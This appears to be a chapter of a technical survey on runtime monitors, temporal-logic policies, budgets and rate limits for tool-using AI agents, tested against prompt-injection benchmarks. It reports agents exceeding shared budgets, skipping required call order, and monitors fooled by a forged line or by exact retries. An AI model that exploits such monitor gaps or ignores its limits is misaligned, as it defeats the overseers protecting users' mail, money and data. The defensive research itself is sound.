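Their remedy runs each call in disposable copies of the tool, made from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, so hidden code has nothing else to leak. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9 to 74.5 percent of runs under the other defenses they tested. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

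This requires the host to run the tool itself, which it can't do with a mail or payroll service on someone else's servers. The developer then has to either trust the service to keep data separate or treat every reply as being as private as the most private data the service has ever received.

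## Policies over the sequence of calls

Label tracking follows each value, so it needs both an interpreter that stores labels and services that keep them. A host that has neither can still record what a run has done and use the record to judge the next call. The simplest way is to run a small state machine beside the program.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the general form. The monitor keeps a state *s*, which starts at *s*₀. When the program requests a call *t*, the monitor computes the state the call would lead to, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*), and checks whether the policy permits *s*′. If it does, the host executes the call and *s*′ becomes the current state. If not, the monitor keeps *s* and returns an explanation to the agent.

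### No outside send after a confidential read

Suppose the mail service marks confidential messages, and the developer wants no mail to go to outsiders once the agent has read one. The monitor for this rule has two states, like Schneider's. It starts each task in an "open" state, which allows every call, and moves to a "closed" state when `mail.read` returns a confidential message. From then on it refuses any `mail.send` to an outside contractor and allows every other call, including mail to colleagues. No call returns it to the open state.

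This machine stops the program that mailed the competitor's contract to Dana. After the read, the monitor refuses the send without looking at `body`. It also stops the versions that leak the price by sending or withholding an innocent message, because it doesn't rely on tracking the price. However, the agent also can't tell Dana about a change of meeting time for the rest of the task, which a label tracker would usually permit.

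The host's monitor must change state after a call's result arrives and before the program receives it. The call `mail.read(id)` contains only an id, so the monitor can't determine whether the message is confidential until the service returns it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines a run so that the record of a call has no result until the tool returns one. The host must also keep the monitor's state between programs. Suppose one program returns the contract to the model, and the model writes a second program that sends it. If the monitor restarts with each program, it will be back in its open state when the second program sends the contract.

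The best-known early rule of this kind is the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash formalized in 1989 for financial firms. A consultant may begin with any client's files, but after opening one bank's files, they may not open a competing bank's. Abadi and Fournet's history-based access control, from 2003, similarly bases the rights of running code on all the code that has run before it, so trusted code normally loses some rights once less trusted code has run.

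### An approval for each deletion

Other rules require an earlier call instead of forbidding a later one. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a monitor blocks a refund because the agent has not yet verified the return receipt. For the office agent, the developer might require a person's approval before each deletion. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when, expresses this rule in one line:

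□ ∀*a*. ( delete(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*) )

The box means "at every point in the run", ∀*a* means "for every message *a*", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". So before the program deletes any message, somebody must have approved the deletion of that message.

The letter *a* appears on both sides of the arrow, so each deletion requires an approval for the same message. If the rule required only that some approval came before each deletion, the employee could approve the deletion of one newsletter, and a loop could then delete all 12,000 messages without breaking the rule. A monitor for this weaker rule needs only a single bit of memory, while a monitor for the full rule must store the set of approved ids, but even 12,000 ids take up very little memory.

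Tying the approval to the object is not always enough. Once the diamond is true, it stays true, so an approved payment could go out repeatedly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a monitor that uses up the user's confirmation each time the agent changes something, so even a retry after a failure needs a new one. The monitor also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the model writes that the user has approved a transfer, the monitor's record doesn't change.

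### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with a small language for such rules. The approval rule would look like this:

```
Before(delete(id = m), True, approve(id = n), m == n)
```

A call that approves some message *n* must come before any call that deletes message *m*, and *n* and *m* must be the same message. `True` means the rule covers every deletion. `After` requires a later call, `Seq` requires two calls in a given order, and `Forall` and `Exists` restrict the arguments of a single tool. A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of a service. In one of the paper's examples, a shop's agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email and the lookup succeeded and returned the owner of that order.

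When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run, translates the record and the rules into logic, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and the model generates another. A rule such as "close every file you open" can't be broken partway through a run, because the agent might still close the file, so Agent-C checks it when the agent tries to finish.

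Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The table gives percentages of tasks without and with it. The last column counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Kept to the policy | Completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
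| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

In 17 further retail tasks, a user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 29.4 percent of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's perfect scores are close to automatic because its rules encode the same policies that the score measures. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, although part of it comes from runs that would otherwise have failed only because they broke policy. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

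Agent-C was built for direct calls. With open models, it intervenes while the model is writing the call and discards only the part that violates the policy. In an agent-written program, the model writes `mail.delete(id)` before `id` has a value, so the solver can't check the call until the code runs. The host could make the same check at that point, but no model would be running to propose a different call.

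### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one rule language to score finished runs, block calls during a run, and train models. Their rule G(search → F cite) requires every search to eventually be followed by a citation. A monitor can block calls only under rules whose violations can be detected partway through a run, the limit that Schneider described. AgentLTL sorts its rules by whether they meet this condition and leaves those that don't, like the citation rule, for the final score.

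The tests used artificial procedures with loops and branches that took 2 to 50 calls to complete correctly. A run's score, from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of the rules it satisfies. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of responding to a violation. "Block-and-warn" refuses the call but allows it if the model immediately repeats the exact same call. "Soft-block" keeps refusing and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

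Block-and-warn raised the average score for five of seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. It slightly lowered the scores of the other two, which were already high. Soft-block lowered the score for three of the seven because it ended runs that the model might still have corrected. Using the score as a training reward raised a small model's share of correct answers on the full benchmark from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, and its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78.

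Correct answers are poor evidence that a model followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4 percent of the unmonitored runs but passed only 15.3 percent of the checks on the overall order of calls. The wrong order did no damage in these artificial tasks, but with real bindings an agent could delete a message before asking for approval and still give a correct final report.

Block-and-warn would be risky for agent-written programs. It treats an exact repeat of a refused call as a sign that the model has considered the warning and is confirming the call. An ordinary retry loop also repeats a call exactly, but without the model considering the warning, so a host using this rule would carry out the call it had just refused.

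### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a 2026 study by Kekatos and colleagues, tested rules like the approval formula on attacks that other researchers had recorded. The study replayed runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, the collection of harmless-looking chains, without running any agents. It checked these runs with MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" refers to variables such as *a*, and "metric" to time limits such as "within the last 24 hours".

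Five generic rules each required an approval before one class of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or a configuration. A script sorted the tools by the words in their names, so `send_money` counted as moving money and `confirm_for_deletion` counted as an approval. A chain that called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete` passed, but one that exported data without a prior approval did not.

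| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| STAC attack chains | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

The AgentDojo runs all came from GPT-4o. Three other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so a fault in MonPoly probably does not explain the result. In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7 percent it fired at that call, still early enough to refuse it. But the monitor would also interrupt almost a third of honest runs, so it is not fit to block calls automatically. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the generic rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

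The false alarms arose mainly because the recordings contained almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. Only 6 of the 483 STAC chains contain one. Without approvals, the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer, legitimate or not, just as a simple list of risky tool names would. In this way, five rules written in temporal logic in effect became per-call checks, which ignore the history of earlier calls.

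The recordings also lacked timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to show that rules with time limits work. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. These tests show that the language can express timed rules, but they don't measure how well such rules would perform on real agents.

Approvals are common in some recordings of agents. In τ-bench, a simulated user stays in the conversation, and in 52.5 percent of the 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before a call that changes something. But τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so the study could not measure attack detection on it. A fair test of approval rules would need recordings with both attacks and a user who can answer approval requests.

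The rules did better where the recordings held useful history. For example, two banking runs might make the same three calls: reading the inbox, listing past transactions and sending money. In the honest run, the agent sends the money to a supplier who appears in the list of transactions, while in the attacked run it sends the money to an account number that appears only in an email. A rule that flags a transfer only when the payee is missing from earlier account data can tell these runs apart, but a per-call check can't.

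In banking, this rule flagged 24.0 percent of honest runs, compared with 44.0 percent for the generic rule on moving money. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0 percent instead of 79.2 percent. There were only 25 honest banking runs, so the first change amounts to five fewer false alarms. In a larger comparison of 700 honest banking runs from many models, the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for email recipients in the office tasks cut false alarms from 15.2 to 10.9 percent and detection from 42.5 to 39.2 percent.

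A rule of this kind can fail if it takes a payee's history from untrusted text. One forged line made the monitor accept 94 to 99 percent of the transfers and emails it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only values returned by lookups the agent itself had made prevented this in every case tested.

The host of an agent with typed bindings has much better information than these recordings contain. It can record the time of each call and each approval as it happens, and the developer can classify five bindings by hand instead of guessing from their names. Classifying by hand doesn't work for agents with a shell, because a command can do almost anything. *Tether* (2026) infers what such agents are doing from the requests their commands make to the operating system. In the runs from two coding benchmarks whose actions it could model, it caught every violation with 2.3 to 5.0 percent false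 alarms.

Rules about the order of calls would miss some harms even with perfect records. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a collection of agent records labeled safe or unsafe, and the generic rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe ones. Most of those records are unsafe because of what a text says, such as bad advice, which can't be detected from the order of the calls.

### Who writes the rules

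For the office agent, a developer could write the two rules above in an afternoon. The company has to make the harder decisions, such as which messages count as confidential. A larger organization records these decisions in written policies, often pages long, and someone has to turn them into rules.

Even careful people make mistakes when classifying tools. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, the first version of the script looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools with "slack" in their names. It also misclassified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

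A language model can draft the rules instead. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the drafted rules gave the same results as the hand-written ones, although they contained some redundant checks.

Yu and colleagues had more trouble when they used an open model with 26 billion parameters to extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 37 percent had structural defects, as did 13 percent of the 53 for retail. One clause in the retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. Another candidate rule required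 the user's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

A simple program found these defects by comparing each candidate rule with the tools' schemas. It repaired or rejected the faulty ones and merged duplicates, leaving 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. With these rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The checks were still needed with a stronger extraction model, which wrote a rule requiring authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used, although the system had no authentication tool.

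Schemas can't show that a rule has the wrong meaning. In a third domain, telecoms, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone would send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old runs. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition on the tool that resumes a suspended phone line refused none of 44 calls. A developer with a log of past runs can apply this test to any new rule before turning it on.

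A third option is to learn what normal behavior looks like from past runs instead of writing rules. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records where each argument's value came from: the user's request, a trusted tool, or an untrusted source such as incoming mail. From labeled past runs, it learns which combinations of calls and sources occur in legitimate work and which occur in attacks. One of its tests warns when two actions occur in a sequence that no legitimate run contained, such as forwarding an email and then immediately deleting it. If the patterns don't settle whether a call is legitimate, the system checks a list of argument values from earlier legitimate runs, then has a language model compare the call with the user's request.

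In the main result, Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3 percent of successful attacks and allows 95.1 percent of benign runs on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. But Sequeira and colleagues tested it on the same runs they had fitted the patterns to. The table shows how the same version did on runs that were not used for fitting.

| Runs used to fit the patterns | Attacks blocked | Honest runs allowed |
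|---|---|---|
| the test runs themselves | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| a separate, larger collection only | 95.0% | 79.1% |

When the system has learned from a different kind of work, its detection rate hardly changes, but it blocks about one in five benign runs. A second version, which uses a standard machine-learning classifier, did better on the larger collection, where it blocked 96.8 percent of harmful runs and allowed 96.4 percent of benign ones, measured on runs held out from fitting. It did worse on the two benchmarks, where it had few benign runs to learn from (only 11 for the shopping agent).

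Learned patterns are also meant to catch attacks rather than accidents. Legitimate cleanup tasks contain long series of deletions, so a system that learned from them would probably allow the 12,000th deletion as readily as the second. Someone has to decide what the user would not accept and write a rule about approvals or the number of deletions.

### When calls run in parallel

All of these rules refer to what came earlier, which assumes that the calls have an order. A program can start several calls at once:

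```js
await Promise.all([
  mail.read(id),
  mail.send("dana@contractor.example", "The meeting is at three."),
]);
```

The program requests the read and then immediately requests the send, before it has received the message. The text to Dana was therefore fixed before the program had the message and can't contain anything from it. But if the message turns out to be confidential, this run, judged by the order of the requests, breaks the rule against sending after a confidential read. For this rule, the monitor can safely treat the read as happening when its result reaches the program. An approval should likewise count only once the person has given it, so a deletion that the program requests alongside the approval has to wait or fail. A log that numbers calls in the order of the requests, as Cloudflare's does, is not enough by itself to decide either case.

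The monitor itself can also fail when calls run in parallel. Suppose an approval covers one payment, and the program requests the payment twice at the same time. If the monitor checks both requests before recording either, it finds the approval unused both times and allows both payments. To prevent this, it must check and update the state in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang recommend the same for limits that several agents share, and note that the guarantee of one recent system, Bounded Agents, holds only if the system admits calls one at a time.

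Putting every call in a queue would solve both problems but lose the speed of parallel calls. *Metis* (2026) states a more precise aim, which is to order calls only when they interfere with one another. Deleting 900 different approved messages in parallel is harmless under the approval rule, because no deletion affects whether the rule allows another. The author of a rule can also specify which orders are acceptable. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of calls, and a "shuffle" operator marks the parts that may interleave.

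Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many of the ordering violations in their tests happened because models took shortcuts, such as issuing calls in one parallel batch when the procedure required them one after another.

### When the monitor refuses a call halfway through

Suppose the employee asks the agent to update 40 contractors, and the program handles them one by one. For each, it reads the latest message about that contractor's project and sends a short status note. The thirteenth message is confidential, so reading it closes the machine. The monitor blocks the thirteenth note, and the program stops with an error, leaving 28 contractors without updates. The machine stays closed for the rest of the task, so a second attempt would fail at the first note. If a person lifts the restriction and the model runs the program again unchanged, the first twelve contractors get the same note twice.

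In a direct loop, the model can often recover from a refusal by using the explanation to choose its next call. In *MENTOR* (2026), the explanation identifies a call that has to come first or supplies corrected arguments. Yu and colleagues return the rule and the policy clause behind it. But when an agent-written program makes the call, the explanation goes to code that the model wrote before the refusal. Unless that code handles it, the explanation has no effect until the program ends. A program that catches every error, like the one that treated failed searches as "no replies", may hide the refusal from the model altogether. The host can prevent this by adding a list of refused calls to whatever the program returns.

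Stopping the program at the first refusal isn't always safe. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run in the middle of a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and conclude that the right response depends on the task. If a program withdraws money from one account with one call and deposits it in another with a second, refusing only the second call may be worse than allowing or refusing both.

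Finding the violation before the program runs would be better. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), CaMeLoT does this by translating an agent's whole plan into a state machine and checking it against temporal rules before the first call. Such a check could detect that the program emails outsiders after reading messages, but not that the thirteenth message is confidential, because the program has not read it yet. The check would therefore have to reject the program for every set of messages or leave the decision to the monitor.

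If the program reads all 40 messages before it sends any notes, the machine closes before the first note goes out, and the refusal doesn't leave the task half done. The employee can then remove the thirteenth project from the list and start a new task for the other 39.

When a call times out, the host doesn't know whether it took effect. Zhou and Zhang advise recording the request and assuming that it may have succeeded until the service confirms otherwise. Under this rule, the monitor counts an approval as used after a payment times out, even though the payment may never have gone through. They also point out that later actions can't undo a disclosure, so any note that reached the wrong contractor before the refusal stays with that contractor.

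## Budgets and rate limits for each binding

A budget limits the total use of a binding within a stated scope, such as 1,000 deletions per task. A rate limit restricts its use per unit of time, such as one deletion a second. Both are sequence-level policies, but they need very little memory. A monitor can enforce them by counting calls, so they don't depend on the mail service marking messages correctly, as the rule about confidential mail does, or on somebody being there to approve, as the approval rule does.

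### Total loss and speed

If no single deletion can add more than *L* to the user's loss, a budget of *B* deletions limits the loss from deletions in a run to *B* × *L*, whatever program the model wrote. With a budget of 1,000, the newsletter program makes its 900 deletions and finishes. The program with the undefined filter requests 12,000 deletions, but the monitor blocks all but the first 1,000, so 11,000 messages remain.

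A budget of 1,000 deletions limits the size of the mistake but doesn't make the program more accurate, and all 1,000 deleted messages may be the wrong ones. If the search returns the newest messages first, the loop probably deletes 1,000 recent messages and no old newsletters. If the order is random, about 75 of the 1,000 are newsletters.

The formula also requires *L* to cover the worst deletion at any point in the run, such as the one that removes the last copy of a contract.

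The usual way to build a rate limit is a token bucket. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens a model produces. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each call uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the monitor delays or refuses the call. In *t* seconds, a program can use at most the *b* tokens in a full bucket plus the *rt* that arrive, so it can make at most *b* + *rt* calls.

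With a token bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one a second, a program can delete at most 20 + 103 = 123 messages in 103 seconds. The September script deleted 48,218 files in that time. In the three minutes that Yue spent typing messages to OpenClaw, the limit would be 200 deletions. The same rate limit slows the legitimate newsletter job from a few seconds to almost 15 minutes.

The bucket limits the rate of calls but not their total, so the faulty loop would still empty the mailbox in about three hours and twenty minutes. The rate limit helps only if a person or a program detects the problem sooner. A developer can therefore choose the refill rate based on the response time. If a response takes five minutes and the developer wants to lose at most 50 messages, a bucket of 20 can gain only one token every ten seconds. At that rate, the newsletter job takes nearly two and a half hours.

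It makes sense to use both limits. Without a rate limit, a loop as fast as the September script would use up a budget of 1,000 deletions in about two seconds, before anyone could react. A slow loop could stay under the rate limit and empty the mailbox overnight if there were no budget.

Anthropic counts each call made from code separately toward its rate limits, so a program that makes 900 deletions counts as 900 calls. A developer's own limit on `mail.delete` should also apply to each call, because counting only the outer call that submits the program would record all 900 deletions as one call.

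Delaying parallel calls can make them all time out. Anthropic requires the application to return the results of all pending calls in one message. If a program requests 900 deletions at once and the host spaces them a second apart, all 900 calls time out after four minutes, while the host is still carrying out the deletions. Claude typically retries after such an error. Refusing the excess calls immediately avoids the timeout, but a program may mishandle the refusals.

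### What to count

A budget for the office agent might look like this.

| Binding | Budget per task | Worst run within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.delete` | 1,000 messages | deletes 1,000 messages the user wanted |
| `mail.read` | 2,000 messages | copies the 2,000 most private messages |
| `mail.send` | 40 recipients | sends those copies to an outsider in one message |
| `staff.averageSalary` | 10 queries | reveals nine salaries |

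A few calls can still do a lot of harm. Ten salary queries can reveal nine salaries by subtraction, so a privacy budget suits that binding better than a limit on the number of calls.

Calls are also a poor unit for a budget when one call can do a lot. If `mail.deleteMany` accepts 1,000 ids, a budget of ten calls allows 10,000 deletions, so the budget should count deleted messages. `mail.delete` should draw on the same budget, since a program could otherwise use up two separate budgets. For a database the natural unit may be rows, and for payments it is money.

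*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses separate budgets for quantities such as money, paid calls, units of risk and disclosures to a particular recipient. An agent can't exchange one for another without separate authorization, so saving money doesn't entitle it to extra disclosures.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) sets aside a reserve for the loss that each action might cause. For the office agent, deleting a newsletter might use one point, an invoice 20 and a signed contract 1,000. A budget of 1,000 points would cover all 900 newsletters but only 50 invoices. A weighted budget tracks harm better than a plain count, provided that the host can distinguish an invoice from a newsletter before deleting it and that someone has chosen sensible point values. The reserves also have to be set high to be safe, so the budget usually runs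 out before the actual losses reach it.

Some systems apply a single cap to all tools together. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defense against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows 400 tool calls per task. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), on attacks that run up the bill, uses caps of 10, 15 and 30 calls. Even the cap of 400 would stop the newsletter job less than halfway through, yet it would let the agent send 400 messages to outsiders. With a separate budget for each binding, the developer can allow many deletions but few messages.

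### Which calls share a budget

A budget for each program is easy to build from the `caller` field, but the model can write another program when the first one stops. If each new program gets 1,000 deletions, twelve programs can empty the mailbox. A budget for the whole task prevents this, but not the slow loss from a daily cleanup that deletes 400 messages.

Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that *n* tasks, each with a fresh budget of *B*, can use *nB* in total, so an attacker can split a large goal into small tasks. They recommend a rolling budget for each user as well as one for each task. If the employee's agent could delete at most 1,000 messages per task and 3,000 per month, the daily cleanup would stop on the eighth day.

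Agents that run in parallel raise the same problem. If *k* agents each have a separate budget of *B*, together they can use *k* × *B*. For example, four agents that may each delete 1,000 messages can delete 4,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a team of a planner, an executor and a verifier with a shared budget of 20 command runs. With no enforcement, the team exceeded its budget in all five trials, using about three times the allowed number of runs. When the agents could see the live count, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the software around them refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it, and their average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials are too few to estimate how often teams ignore a count, but an enforced limit holds whether or not they do.

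Another option is to split the budget in advance, giving each agent *B*/*k*. This keeps the total within *B* even if the agents can't reach a shared counter. Zhu and Wang prove that agents cut off from one another can safely keep using the budget only if each already has its own share. The drawback is that some of the budget may go unused. If four agents have 250 deletions each and one of them finds 400 of the newsletters, it stops 150 short while the others still have deletions left.

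Agents also hand work to other agents. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts the helper's allowance from the delegating agent's, so the two can't use the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts each call against the budgets of the agent that made it and every agent above it in the chain.

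Repairs need a shared limit too. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier, finished step. If each step has its own repair budget, two steps can keep repairing each other forever. The paper's proof that such a workflow eventually stops requires one repair budget for the whole workflow.

### Who sets the number

Neither the program nor anything it reads should be able to raise the program's budget. The developer can set a default budget from records of honest tasks, for example at a level that one in a hundred of them would hit.

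A developer can also base the budget on how much damage the user could repair. At 40 messages an hour, the employee would need 25 hours to restore 1,000 messages, well within the 30 days before they are permanently lost. Restoring 10,000 would take 250 hours, more than a full-time employee works in 30 days, so that budget would be too high. This assumes that the messages are equally valuable and that the employee notices the loss soon enough.

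The task often gives the best estimate of a legitimate job's size. But a request like "delete my old newsletters" contains no number, so the program gets one only by searching. If a faulty search returns 12,000 emails, a budget based on its results will allow 12,000 deletions. The developer therefore needs to set an upper limit that the search can't change, and a person can approve more when a job needs it.

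### Checking and reserving in one step

Parallel calls can defeat a counter in the same way as a single-use approval. Suppose the program has one deletion left and requests 100 at once. In these two versions of the host's code, `left` is the number of deletions remaining:

```js
// Wrong: other calls can run during the await
if (left > 0) {
  await service.delete(id);
  left = left - 1;
}

// Right: the host reserves the deletion before making it
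if (left > 0) {
  left = left - 1;
  await service.delete(id);
}
```

In the wrong version, all 100 calls can pass the check before any lowers the counter. The host then makes 100 deletions, and the counter ends at −99. In the right version, the first call lowers the counter to zero before any other call can check it. JavaScript doesn't switch to another call between the check and the decrement, so together they act as one atomic (indivisible) step. If several host processes share the counter, the developer needs a lock or a database transaction to get the same effect.

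*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this race with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent made one call to a language model, which used 23 units. In each of 30 trials without a lock, all three passed the check and together used 69 units. With a lock and a reservation before each call, they never exceeded the budget. The trials were almost identical, so they show how the race works, but not how often it would occur in practice.

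The experiment also shows that a cautious budget can block calls unnecessarily. The number of units a model call will use isn't known in advance, so Khan's program reserved 31 for each one. Only one agent could proceed, although two calls would have fit within the 60 units. Dividing the units equally was worse, because each agent got 20, less than the reservation, and none could start. Deletions are easier to budget because each one always counts as one.

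If the call succeeds, the host counts the reservation as spent. If the service confirms that nothing happened, the host returns the reservation to the budget. If the call times out, the host should keep it reserved, just as it treats an approval as used.

Zhu and Wang illustrate the danger with two workers that may make two payments in total. Worker B makes one payment. Worker A requests the other but gets no reply, so the software returns A's share to the budget. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments, although the software followed its accounting rules at every step.

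Wei and Xiong prove that with atomic reservations and a budget of *B*, the number of completed actions never exceeds *B*, however many agents and retries are involved. They do this by showing that spent and reserved amounts together never exceed *B*. They assume that the counter is accurate and that the host recognizes a retry as the same action. If the host can't reach the counter, it has to refuse the call.

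A budget that exactly matches the number of planned calls doesn't allow for retries. If a program needs 900 deletions, has a budget of 900, and 30 of them time out, it can't retry those 30 if the host counts retries as new calls. A budget of 1,000 would cover them.

### ToolFence

ToolFence, the defense that Li and colleagues compared with CaMeL, derives its budgets from the user's request. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives only the request and the host's own tool schemas. It writes a list of capabilities, meaning permissions for particular kinds of call.

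Each capability specifies a tool, the effect it may have (such as a payment or a deletion), where the sensitive arguments must come from, and how many calls the agent may make. Some arguments must exactly match a value in the request or in a trusted record. Others must come from a specific field of a specific tool's result. The agent can choose the remaining arguments freely.

If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the list contains a capability for one payment of that amount to that recipient. If an injected message causes the agent to propose the same payment to Mallory, the monitor blocks the call because the recipient doesn't match. If the agent proposes the correct payment twice, the second one fails because the first used up the budget.

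The monitor makes these checks without a language model. It also checks whether the task has reached the right stage and reserves one use of the capability in the same atomic step. It then deducts the use if the call succeeded, restores it if the call was never carried out, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. When no capability covers a call, an isolated model can review the request and grant a new capability, but the agent must then propose the call again.

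On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence lowered attack success from 21.2 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 2.0 points, to 64.3 percent. On a subset of 200 cases, the agent took 1.63 times as long as without a defense. ToolFence did worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, where it lowered attack success from 76.3 percent to 29.4 percent.

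These results don't show how much the budget contributed. On another benchmark, with Llama 3.3, removing the argument checks raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 percent, but Li and colleagues did not run the same test without the budget. They did test the budget on a set of proposed calls. For banking tasks, adding it to the other checks reduced the share of unauthorized calls that ToolFence accepted from 45.2 to 6.0 percent, and it refused no legitimate calls. Because they deliberately added calls that reused an exhausted budget, the test shows that the budget stops repeats but not how common repeats are.

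ToolFence doesn't apply the budget to reads or to capabilities marked as reusable, so the reads in the office example would be unlimited as long as their arguments passed the checks. A program could calculate every salary in the company, and the support agent's program could copy all 80,000 customer records.

The exemption for reusable capabilities matters most for bulk deletion. The model that writes the capabilities receives a request to delete old newsletters that doesn't say how many. It can either guess a budget, which would stop the job early if it were too low, or mark the capability as reusable. If a reusable capability accepted any id from `mail.search`, the faulty loop could delete all 12,000 messages, because every id came from the search.

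### What Trident and Agent Contracts meter

*Trident* (November 2026) describes a system whose main budgets limit how much untrusted text can influence the agent. As in CaMeL, the planning model never reads this text. A quarantined model answers the planning model's questions by choosing from a fixed set of answers, and the monitor counts each answer against a budget in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

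An "influence budget", *β*, limits these answers, and a "feedback budget", *σ*, limits signals that an attacker might affect, such as whether a call failed. With everything else fixed, an attacker who controls the text can produce at most 2^(*β* + *σ*) different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, the text can't change the agent's plan.

At realistic settings, this bound is very loose. In tests on tasks that depend on outside content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow about 17 million sequences, and one of them might be a loop that deletes the whole mailbox. According to the paper itself, a single bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it.

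Trident therefore limits the number of calls separately, using state machines like those for the office agent. One example policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file and requires the user's approval for further payments.

Smaller information budgets stop some attacks but also prevent the agent from completing some tasks. In a replay of the GPT-4.1 runs, capping each budget at 32 bits reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2 to 49.0 percent. It also reduced the attack success rate from 4.1 to 3.1 percent, assuming the user approved every request. These figures are estimates, because a planner given the tighter budget in its prompt might have produced a different plan.

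*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) describes contracts that mainly limit what an agent consumes. The limits can cover model tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money. An agent can give part of its budget to other agents, but their shares can't add up to more than it has. Unused amounts return to a common pool.

In a test on 70 programming problems, agents under a contract used 90 percent fewer tokens on average than agents without one. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60.0 percent for the other agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contract allowed three rounds of revision, while the other agents had six, so part of the reduction in tokens came from the lower limit on revisions.

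Ye and Tan's system checks consumption only between actions, so a single action can exceed the budget before the next check. In one trial of a research task, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The shares assigned to the agents added up correctly in all 50 trials, but this doesn't prevent an agent from using more than its share.

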